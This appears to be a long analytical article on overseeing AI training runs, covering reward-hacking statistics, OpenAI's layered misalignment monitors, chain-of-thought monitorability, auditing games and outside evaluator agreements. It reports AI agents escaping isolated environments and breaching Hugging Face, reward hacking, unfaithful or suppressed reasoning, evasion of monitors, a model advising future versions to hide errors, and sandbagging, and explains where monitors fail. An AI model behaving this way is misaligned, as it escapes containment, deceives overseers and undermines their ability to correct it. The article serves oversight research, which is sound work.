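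Task length explains part of the gap between the tests and real use. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps. The chance of seeing at least one is 0.5 percent in a test of 50 steps and 39 percent in a task of 5,000. The risk probably grows faster than that, because the steps aren't independent. A model that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle has many chances to find a way around it, while a short test ends after the first refusal.

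Individual steps could also look acceptable when the sequence as a whole did not. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. The company also wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. Part of the fix was training the model to remember its instructions better, because OpenAI found that its memory of them got worse as tasks grew longer. This training kept the model within bounds for longer.

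To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This is modest evidence, because the set was small, the model didn't always repeat its earlier actions, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these same failures in mind. After several weeks of renewed use, the company reported no serious circumvention.

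### Why rising reward can't separate skill from cheating

Two of these cases involve a model earning credit, or trying to, in a way that its developers had not intended. During reinforcement learning this is reward hacking, and the reward curve cannot reveal it. If a program gives 1 for every task that passes its checks and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is

$$R = s + h$$

where *s* is the share of rollouts that pass because the model did the task, and *h* is the share that pass because it exploited the scoring. The dashboard shows only the sum. Two invented runs can end at the same point:

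| | Start | Run A, end | Run B, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by doing the task | 40% | 68% | 40% |
| Passed by exploiting the scoring | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Mean reward | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The model in Run A has become much better at the tasks. The one in Run B has learned nothing except how to cheat.

The training method described earlier, which compares the rollouts in a group, can favor cheating on the hardest tasks. Suppose a programming task has a faulty test that no honest solution can pass, so the model can learn only to cheat from it. As long as all eight rollouts in a group fail, the software drops the group and the model learns nothing. If one rollout then passes by exploiting the test, the group's mean reward is 0.125, and the cheating rollout receives +0.875, which is its reward of 1 minus the mean. An honest success in a group where three of eight succeed receives only +0.625.

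A developer can compare the reward with scores on separate benchmarks. If the reward rises and the benchmark scores don't, the model may have learned a trick that works only in the training environment. But a habit such as guessing what hidden tests contain can raise both, so a person or a program has to examine the rollouts to estimate *h*.

Reward hacking may do more than inflate the score. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model became more broadly misaligned after it learned reward hacking in environments from the company's production training. Mean reward would rise while this misalignment developed. Similarly, models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The reward-hacking result matters more for developers because any large reinforcement-learning run may contain tasks with exploitable scoring,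 whereas nobody sets out to train a commercial model on insecure code.

### Probes for reward hacking

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire tried to detect reward hacking from activations. It first estimated how common the behavior is in three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of rollouts on three benchmarks that require a model to act over many steps.

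These figures depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution, which defeats the purpose of a test, but also recognizing an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which may not change the result. The figures also come from finished models on benchmarks, so they do not estimate *h* in any training run. They do suggest that the models' training had not discouraged these behaviors.

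To find an internal signal, the researchers used simple synthetic examples of code and took the difference between average activations, much as Chen and colleagues did for persona vectors. This gave them a direction in the model's activations. To interpret it, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that moved the activations furthest along it. One was about computers that manufacturers build to be fast only in speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the maps. These passages have little in common with the synthetic code except the idea of gaming a measure, which is good evidence that the direction tracks something more general than a style of programming. It doesn't show that a model knows it is cheating as a person would.

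Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models missed when they read the written reasoning, and also worked on material quite unlike their training data. The main reason to use probes is the volume of text. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. One person reading a transcript every minute without a break would need more than 900 years, and having a second language model read everything is slow and expensive.

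Goodfire sells software for inspecting models, so it has a commercial interest in these results. A developer would still have to validate such a probe on its own model, and the share of alarms that are real would again depend on how common the problem is. With the error rates of the hypothetical probe in the previous section (95 percent of bad cases detected, 5 percent of good ones flagged), 16 percent of alarms would be real if one in 100 rollouts were hacks, compared with 95 percent if half were. When cheating is that common, the probe might be most useful for listing tasks that set off many alarms, because those tasks probably have faulty scoring. Goodfire proposes repairing them before training continues. Using the probe's score as part of the reward would be riskier, as the earlier experiment with a fixed probe showed.

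### How OpenAI monitors its reinforcement-learning runs

The most detailed public account of monitoring inside a company is OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July, in which agents that it was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face. The system checks cheaply at first and spends more computing power on whatever looks suspicious:

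1. Activation probes scan the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, and looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
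4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an exception. OpenAI skips the probes and uses the reviewer model directly for reinforcement-learning runs of its most advanced models and for all internal use of Codex, its programming agent. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more, and OpenAI is moving toward a check at least every 30 minutes. The first check on these training runs therefore uses text and actions, and activations play no part in deciding what gets reviewed.

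OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. Where it uses them, it therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the traffic they do not flag. This sample works well for recurring problems, because if the probes miss a habit that occurs 59 times, there is a 95 percent chance that the reviewer receives at least one instance. A single unusual event that the probes miss has a 95 percent chance of never reaching the reviewer.

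OpenAI supports the system with two detection times, which are different kinds of evidence:

| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Internal cybersecurity evaluation | Reinforcement-learning run |
| Monitors for misaligned behavior during the event | Off | On |
| First alert | About 30 minutes after the escape, in a later replay | Within 15 minutes, live |
| Human review | None prompted by these monitors | Began 3 minutes after the alert |

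OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its current monitors running. Business Today reports that the monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. That seems likely, but the company improved its monitors after studying the same incident, and no outside body has published a check of the replay. A replay also doesn't test whether someone would have understood the alert and acted on it. There were early signs in July. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes an outage that led staff to investigate and lock down a piece of software without realizing the scale of what was happening. OpenAI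 has admitted that such signs "could have triggered an earlier response."

The September case is stronger evidence because the monitors flagged a problem during a real run, after a model had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened their containment, and resumed on 1 October. The loss and the reward played no part in the detection, the pause or the restart, since a model can leave its environment and still be learning its tasks well.

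One success doesn't give a detection rate, and OpenAI's account would not include an incident that every layer missed. The company tries to find such misses with simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and teams that try to evade the monitors. It has also begun to plot the results over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes how the company counts flags for misaligned behavior across the steps of reinforcement learning, alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits.

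Such a curve is useful, but it is also an average, and its meaning depends on the monitor. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches eight of the ten. If the model later misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only four, the number of flags halves. A real comparison has the same ambiguity. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many of the more serious flags as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Astra may well behave better, but we can't conclude that from the number of flags alone.

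### Reasoning text as a signal

Much of this monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working toward an answer. This text is an output, because the model produces it token by token and anyone with access can read it without special tools. It also resembles an internal signal, because a model may write an intention there that never appears in its answer. The long-horizon model, for instance, wrote that it was trying to get around a security check.

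OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. In a December 2025 study, OpenAI found that monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than those that read the reasoning. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor.

A model's written reasoning is still an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Anthropic then rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead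 of mentioning the hints, so a monitor that relied on their reasoning would have missed the reward hacking. A later paper by Zaman and Srivastava qualifies the first result by showing that a hint can influence the written steps without being named. For some models, other measures classed more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful.

Reasoning text can even mislead a monitor. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. The number of records and the cause of the difference are unknown. A persuasive explanation may have swayed the reviewer, or two models from the same family may have the same blind spots. The result conflicts with OpenAI's earlier finding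 that reasoning helps, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so it is safest for a developer to test its monitor both with and without the reasoning.

Training can also make a model's reasoning text less reliable as evidence. If the reward depends on that text, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI tries to avoid grading the reasoning, but an automated scan found that it had done so by accident in some runs, including those for GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found this evidence largely but not wholly reassuring. A reward curve would not have exposed the mistake, because grading the reasoning changes what the reward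 measures but not necessarily how the curve looks. The scan depended on OpenAI's records of its graders' inputs.

### What falling loss means for monitoring

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study of how these signals change with training. It used two proxies for monitorability, and a rise in either suggests that the model has become harder to monitor.

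The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. Suppose a calculation has twelve steps. A model that can carry out only three steps between written notes has to write three notes on the way to the answer, and a monitor can use them to follow its progress. A model that can carry out six steps at a time needs only one note, and one that can carry out all twelve needs none. That last model might still write everything down, but its overseers can no longer count on it to do so.

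The second proxy is controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI tests this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain keywords relevant to the problem. A model that can solve a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome" in its reasoning might also be able to leave out signs of a harmful plan.

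Models' ability to control their own reasoning has changed quickly. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used it and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning had reduced controllability more than tenfold in the models the researchers followed through training, and OpenAI considered the results encouraging. Financial Express gives much higher figures for later models, with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens: 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These three figures can be compared with each other because they cover the same length, but not directly with the 0.3 percent, because control is harder over longer texts.

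Pachocki and colleagues now find that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. The trend that seemed reassuring in March did not hold for the next generation of models.

For the first proxy, the study found that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without written steps. On this finding, a falling loss is evidence that the model is more capable and also that it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Both effects come from the same improvement, so a developer can't expect to gain the ability without losing visibility into the model's thinking. This helps explain why Pachocki wants to tie limits on perplexity to progress in monitoring.

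Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. A model that can reason silently or edit its reasoning may still be unable to hide something from a monitor. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. But when OpenAI told Astra that it was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less reasoning, and some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the next version was better than Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

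The base model's loss is at best a partial warning, because it can't reflect how reinforcement learning later affects controllability. Design changes can matter too. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token of its reasoning, which may mean that less of the reasoning appears in the text. Three safety researchers had raised concerns about monitorability before OpenAI fired them around the start of October. The company says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. One of them co-wrote the November study.

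Developers have some control over how easy a model is to monitor. In earlier work, OpenAI found that a relatively small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for each answer, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. To know what it is giving up, a developer has to measure monitorability directly during training. OpenAI says it takes these measurements both during training and before release.

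## What access an outside evaluator needs to judge a training run

Customers and regulators usually cannot check the figures a company releases about its own training run. An outside evaluator, a person or organization that assesses a model or a run without having trained it, is limited by the material the company provides. A few thousand queries to the finished model are enough to check some claims, but others require the training data, the logs and the engineers who can explain them.

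### Four levels of access

The lowest level is black-box access, in which an evaluator can only send queries to the final model and read its answers. METR (2026) reports having a generous version of this access in June 2026. OpenAI let it query both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and see the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its harness and answered a questionnaire about risks. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

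White-box access to the final model also lets an evaluator inspect and modify its weights and activations. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs this access. With it, an evaluator can compute which change to a prompt would most raise the probability of a harmful answer, while someone limited to queries has to find such prompts by trial and error. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that prompting misses, or suppress an internal feature and see whether the behavior changes. Apollo Research, which contributed to the paper, adds in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that it wants to establish why a model behaves as it does, as well as how. Apollo Research (2026) also cites evaluation awareness as a reason for deeper access.

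Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could run the evaluator's methods on its own machines and return the results, so the evaluator wouldn't have to take away a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to secure such remote evaluations for both the evaluators and the model's owner.

With a series of checkpoints, the evaluator can repeat any of these tests on earlier versions of the model. Full training records also include the data, code, rollouts, rewards and notes of interventions. The evaluator needs staff to explain these records, because a log may record only that engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and added a dataset. Someone who was there can explain what the engineers had seen and why they thought the dataset would help.

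Developers can also share parts of these levels separately. A company might give an evaluator the training data but not the weights, or let her query 20 checkpoints without seeing their activations.

### Auditing games

A few experiments have tested how much access matters by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents that described supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed flaws.

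Four teams looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing about its hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke odd behavior and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

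We can't tell from the game whether access to the weights or to the data mattered, because the fourth team had neither, though the result is often taken as evidence for white-box access. With only four teams, some of the difference could also be skill or luck. The planted objective was also unusually easy to trace through the data, because documents there described the flaws outright. An auditor would have no such document to find if an objective arose from thousands of slightly misjudged rewards.

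Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI agent with auditing tools. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. So even an auditor with suitable tools can miss a known problem most of the time.

*AuditBench* (2026) made a broader comparison with 56 models that had hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and denied them when asked. An automated auditor investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with black-box tools that used a second model to write varied prompts. Some tools produced useful evidence but didn't improve the auditor's conclusions, apparently because it used them poorly. The result is evidence against a simple rule that deeper access produces better audits. It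 doesn't show that queries are enough, because suitable prompts could bring out the behaviors, and none had a trigger as obscure as a single secret phrase.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute ran a game in which one team trained some models to do badly on certain tests on purpose, and another team tried to tell them apart from models that were simply weak. The second team could not do so reliably. Querying the models failed because the trained ones imitated weaker models convincingly. Measurements of the models' internals were more promising but not dependable. A little training on correct solutions restored the hidden ability, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators fine-tune a model. But this training sometimes also improved the models that were simply weak, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been hiding ability.

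The false alarms may not matter much for a decision about safety. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do if misused can use the score after fine-tuning, whatever caused the improvement. She needs other evidence to judge whether the model deceived its testers.

### Why tests of the final checkpoint may come too late

These games all used finished models. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026), Apollo Research argues that scheming may be hardest to find in a finished model. It defines scheming as pursuing a misaligned goal while hiding it from the developer.

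Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids blatant misbehavior whenever overseers could catch it, and if the overseers can't read its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A model might meet neither condition when it first acquires its goal. It might write out its intentions plainly at an early checkpoint, and later training might stop it from writing them out without removing the goal. Tests of the final checkpoint would then miss the goal, although an evaluator could have found it by testing the earlier one.

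Nobody has shown that this has happened in a commercial model. Apollo says it is very uncertain, that researchers have not yet seen such a model emerge outside experiments, and that scheming might be undetectable at every stage. Apollo also plans to assess training runs itself, so it has a stake in the conclusion.

Better evidence supports the weaker claim that training can hide what an earlier checkpoint would have shown. In OpenAI's test with the falsified log, a late checkpoint of o3 misbehaved almost every time, while the released version almost never did. An evaluator with only the released model would have had no reason to ask what safety training had changed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. OpenAI found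 and published this itself, and an outsider without the training records could not have found it.

Apollo describes three kinds of assessment, each exposing different parts of a company's work. In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator sees only how intermediate checkpoints respond. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the results, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Direct queries are more useful because the evaluator can follow up on an odd answer. But the evaluator needs to see the model's raw reasoning, and a competitor could use large amounts of it to train a rival model.

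A data inspection covers the fine-tuning data, the reinforcement-learning tasks and their graders, and the rollouts. An evaluator needs it because a checkpoint that schemes in an artificial test may never have done so in training. If it was rewarded for scheming during training, the problem is much more serious, because each update made the behavior more likely. The data can also help show whether the cause is one bad dataset, which the developer can remove, or a weak incentive spread over hundreds of tasks. Apollo worries that a company in a hurry will prefer the first explanation.

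In a process review, the developer shares a record of what went wrong and how it responded. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning from its model, adds training examples with more pleasant reasoning, and repeats this whenever alarming reasoning reappears. Each response may be sensible, but together they come close to training the model to write reasoning that doesn't alarm the developer.

An invented calculation shows why the discarded versions of a model matter. A developer branches a run several times and keeps a branch that passes a safety test. The test catches 80 percent of branches with a hidden flaw and never flags a sound one. If one branch in ten has the flaw, the chance that a passing branch has it is

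$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9}\approx 2\%$$

If nine in ten branches have the flaw, the chance that a branch that passed the test has it is 0.18/0.28, or 64 percent. An outsider who sees only the branch that passed can't tell whether one in ten branches had the flaw or nine in ten. She could tell from the log, because about 8 percent of branches would have failed the test in the first case and 72 percent in the second.

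Apollo expects process reviews to be easier to arrange than data inspections, since a developer could share a redacted log. The harder problem is that nobody knows how much correction of this kind is too much. Apollo is optimistic about avoiding delays because evaluators can work while training continues, whereas tests of the final checkpoint hold up the release.

### What each claim requires

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the exact wording of a claim. The table lists the minimum evidence for five claims a developer might make.

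| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The final model has this loss | The test text, the tokenizer and the model's probability for every token in the text | Whether the model trained on the text, and whether users get the same model |
| It lacks this ability | Permission to fine-tune the final model, good tools and enough time | Whether someone will find a better method |
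| A behavior began at this stage | The same tests on checkpoints before and after the stage | What caused it, and whether an undetected form existed earlier |
| Training did not reward subversion | Tasks, graders, rollouts with their rewards, fine-tuning data and a log of interventions | Rare cases, and forms of subversion that nobody recognizes |
| The records describe the run that produced these weights | Data, code, checkpoints, a log fixed in advance, and computing power to rerun parts of the training | Small additions, and parts of the run that nobody repeated |

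Checking the claim about loss requires the least access. The evaluator needs the probability the model gave to each token, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't return but the developer can supply without sharing the weights. The developer can also send the test text to another company, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. To help the evaluator confirm that she tested the model that will be sold, the developer can publish a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different string. Someone then has to check that the product runs on the file with that hash.

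To judge a claim about when a behavior began, an evaluator needs checkpoints more than white-box access. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of 500 tests before reinforcement learning and in 4 percent of 500 afterwards. The difference is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 tests at each checkpoint, it would be only 1.4 standard errors. Even with 500 tests, the result shows only that the rate rose between the two checkpoints.

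Training data can also change what a score means. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behavior. He points out that outsiders need records of the training data to know whether a company trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. A model that practiced similar tests could pass without being any more willing to accept a shutdown in real use.

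The claim that training didn't reward subversion is much harder to verify. With the group method described earlier, the update depends on how a rollout's reward compares with the others in its group, so a high reward alone doesn't show that training favored a subversive rollout. If a rollout that tampered with a log earned 1, the update would have favored it strongly if the other seven in its group earned 0, but not if they also earned 1. The evaluator therefore needs the rewards of the whole group and the rules the software uses to drop or reweight rollouts. Apollo makes a similar point about group size and filtering, which companies treat as secrets.

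The number of rollouts sets another limit. Suppose a run produced 10 million rollouts, and an evaluator examines a random 30,000 without finding any subversion. Even if she would have caught every case in her sample, she can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 10,000, so up to about 1,000 rewarded cases could remain. She can improve on this by searching where subversion is most likely, such as in tasks where the reward rose suddenly. Even then, she can claim only that she found no sign of a common incentive, not that training never rewarded subversion.

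An evaluator can't rule out every hidden objective in a model, however much access she has. She can look for the objectives she has thought of, using methods that have found objectives researchers planted in other models, and report how often those methods fail.

### Checking that the records are genuine

All of this assumes that the records are complete and come from the right run. A company could leave out a dataset or show an evaluator a clean log from a different run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to convince a skeptical outsider that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

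The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. A random procedure that the developer can't control has to set the starting weights and the data order, because the developer could otherwise choose them to produce a hidden effect.

The more direct check is to repeat part of the training. The evaluator loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript. The two won't match exactly, because different machines add numbers in slightly different orders, so she has to allow for a small distance between them. If the developer secretly trained on a large amount of other data in that segment, the distance will be much larger than hardware differences would produce.

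Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the researchers also use a check that takes less. A model temporarily memorizes text it has just trained on, so its loss on that text is a little lower than on similar text it has not seen. Suppose a checkpoint has a loss of 2.60 on unused web pages and 2.55 on the pages that the transcript lists immediately before that checkpoint. The gap suggests that the model trained on those pages. If the gap is missing for many of the listed pages, the developer may have listed data that it never used. The check only requires computing losses, so the verifier can run it at every checkpoint.

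The tests on small language models caught a range of known ways to fake a transcript, but they give no mathematical guarantee, and small changes are the hardest to catch. If a verifier repeats ten random segments of a transcript divided into 143 equal segments, she uses 7 percent of the original computing power. She has a 93 percent chance of missing a single doctored segment, and a roughly even chance of finding at least one if the developer doctored ten.

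If a developer added a few documents to every segment, a verifier who repeated a segment might still miss them, because their effect could be smaller than the difference between machines. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger, which would be fewer than two per segment here. The checks are therefore much better at confirming the bulk of the training data than at ruling out a deliberate backdoor.

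A genuine training transcript can still contain harmful data. It also doesn't show which branches the developer discarded, unless the developer had to register each one when it began. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify in practice because the model generates its own training data. A verifier can use the saved rollouts to repeat the updates, but she also needs to check that the checkpoint would plausibly have produced those rollouts and that the graders gave the recorded rewards.

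The verifier in this scheme sees almost everything a company wants to protect. As far as their published terms show, none of the assessments companies have announced so far includes such a check.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in thezvi:

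| Assessor | What it will examine | Main materials |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, intervention records, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, rollouts from training and evaluation, monitoring records for that run |
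| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents, researchers |
| Goodfire | The insides of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behavior | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |

Apollo will send six people for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News, Apollo will see the rewards and available reasoning from reinforcement-learning runs. This is close to the minimum evidence needed to judge the claim about subversion, but it covers only the models, periods and questions both sides have agreed on.

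METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within the chosen run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides plan about eight more in early 2027 on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to an audit. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

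The publication rules also differ. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

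In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the large consulting firm Accenture, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators are supposed to watch models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to staff. That would cover all four levels, but Anthropic said many details were still unsettled. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the arrangement is not exclusive. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, and Accenture planned to work with other developers.

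The main doubt about this arrangement concerns money. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says pooled or government funds should eventually replace its payments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the day of the announcement, asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fall short of the first condition, because it also sells services based on Anthropic's models under a partnership the two announced in December 2025. Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funds and says it takes no money from AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

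### Whether the access is enough

Critics say OpenAI's agreements are useful but give assessors far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the terms with METR's standard from October, which called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment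 is narrower than METR's proposal.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise and say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are in dispute with OpenAI, but they also know from the inside how such an investigation works. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation.

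The missing conversations matter most for process reviews, because an engineer may record a decision in the official log and discuss the reason for it in a chat. An assessor who can speak only to people chosen by the company may never hear about a discarded branch, and so won't know to ask for its records. OpenAI's terms give Apollo a good range of materials on agreed questions, but few ways to check whether those materials are complete.

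OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for evaluations of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It reserves the right to withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) confirms that the company agreed not to withhold data just because they were unfavorable.

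The security concern is real. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit into a few sentences. A developer can protect a huge training set by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much data can leave them. It can't protect a new training method this way, because an evaluator who understands the method will remember it. Confidentiality agreements help, as they do with financial auditors. The developer can also start by sharing an old run, or only the data used between two neighboring checkpoints that behave differently. If a run has 20 equally spaced checkpoints after the starting model, that is only 5 percent of the data.

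Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, or the questions might lose their value. An evaluator who sends the developer a fixed set of tests to run gives up that secrecy.

These reasons justify controls on devices and data better than they justify letting a company choose which employees an evaluator may interview. An approved list reduces the risk that an employee accidentally reveals a training method. But a company could let the evaluator talk to any employee and manage that risk by reviewing the report for secrets before publication, which OpenAI's terms already provide for.

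In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were always accompanied and used devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the removals. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find faults the staff had missed, but it examined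 the monitoring system and doesn't show how well outsiders can judge a training run.

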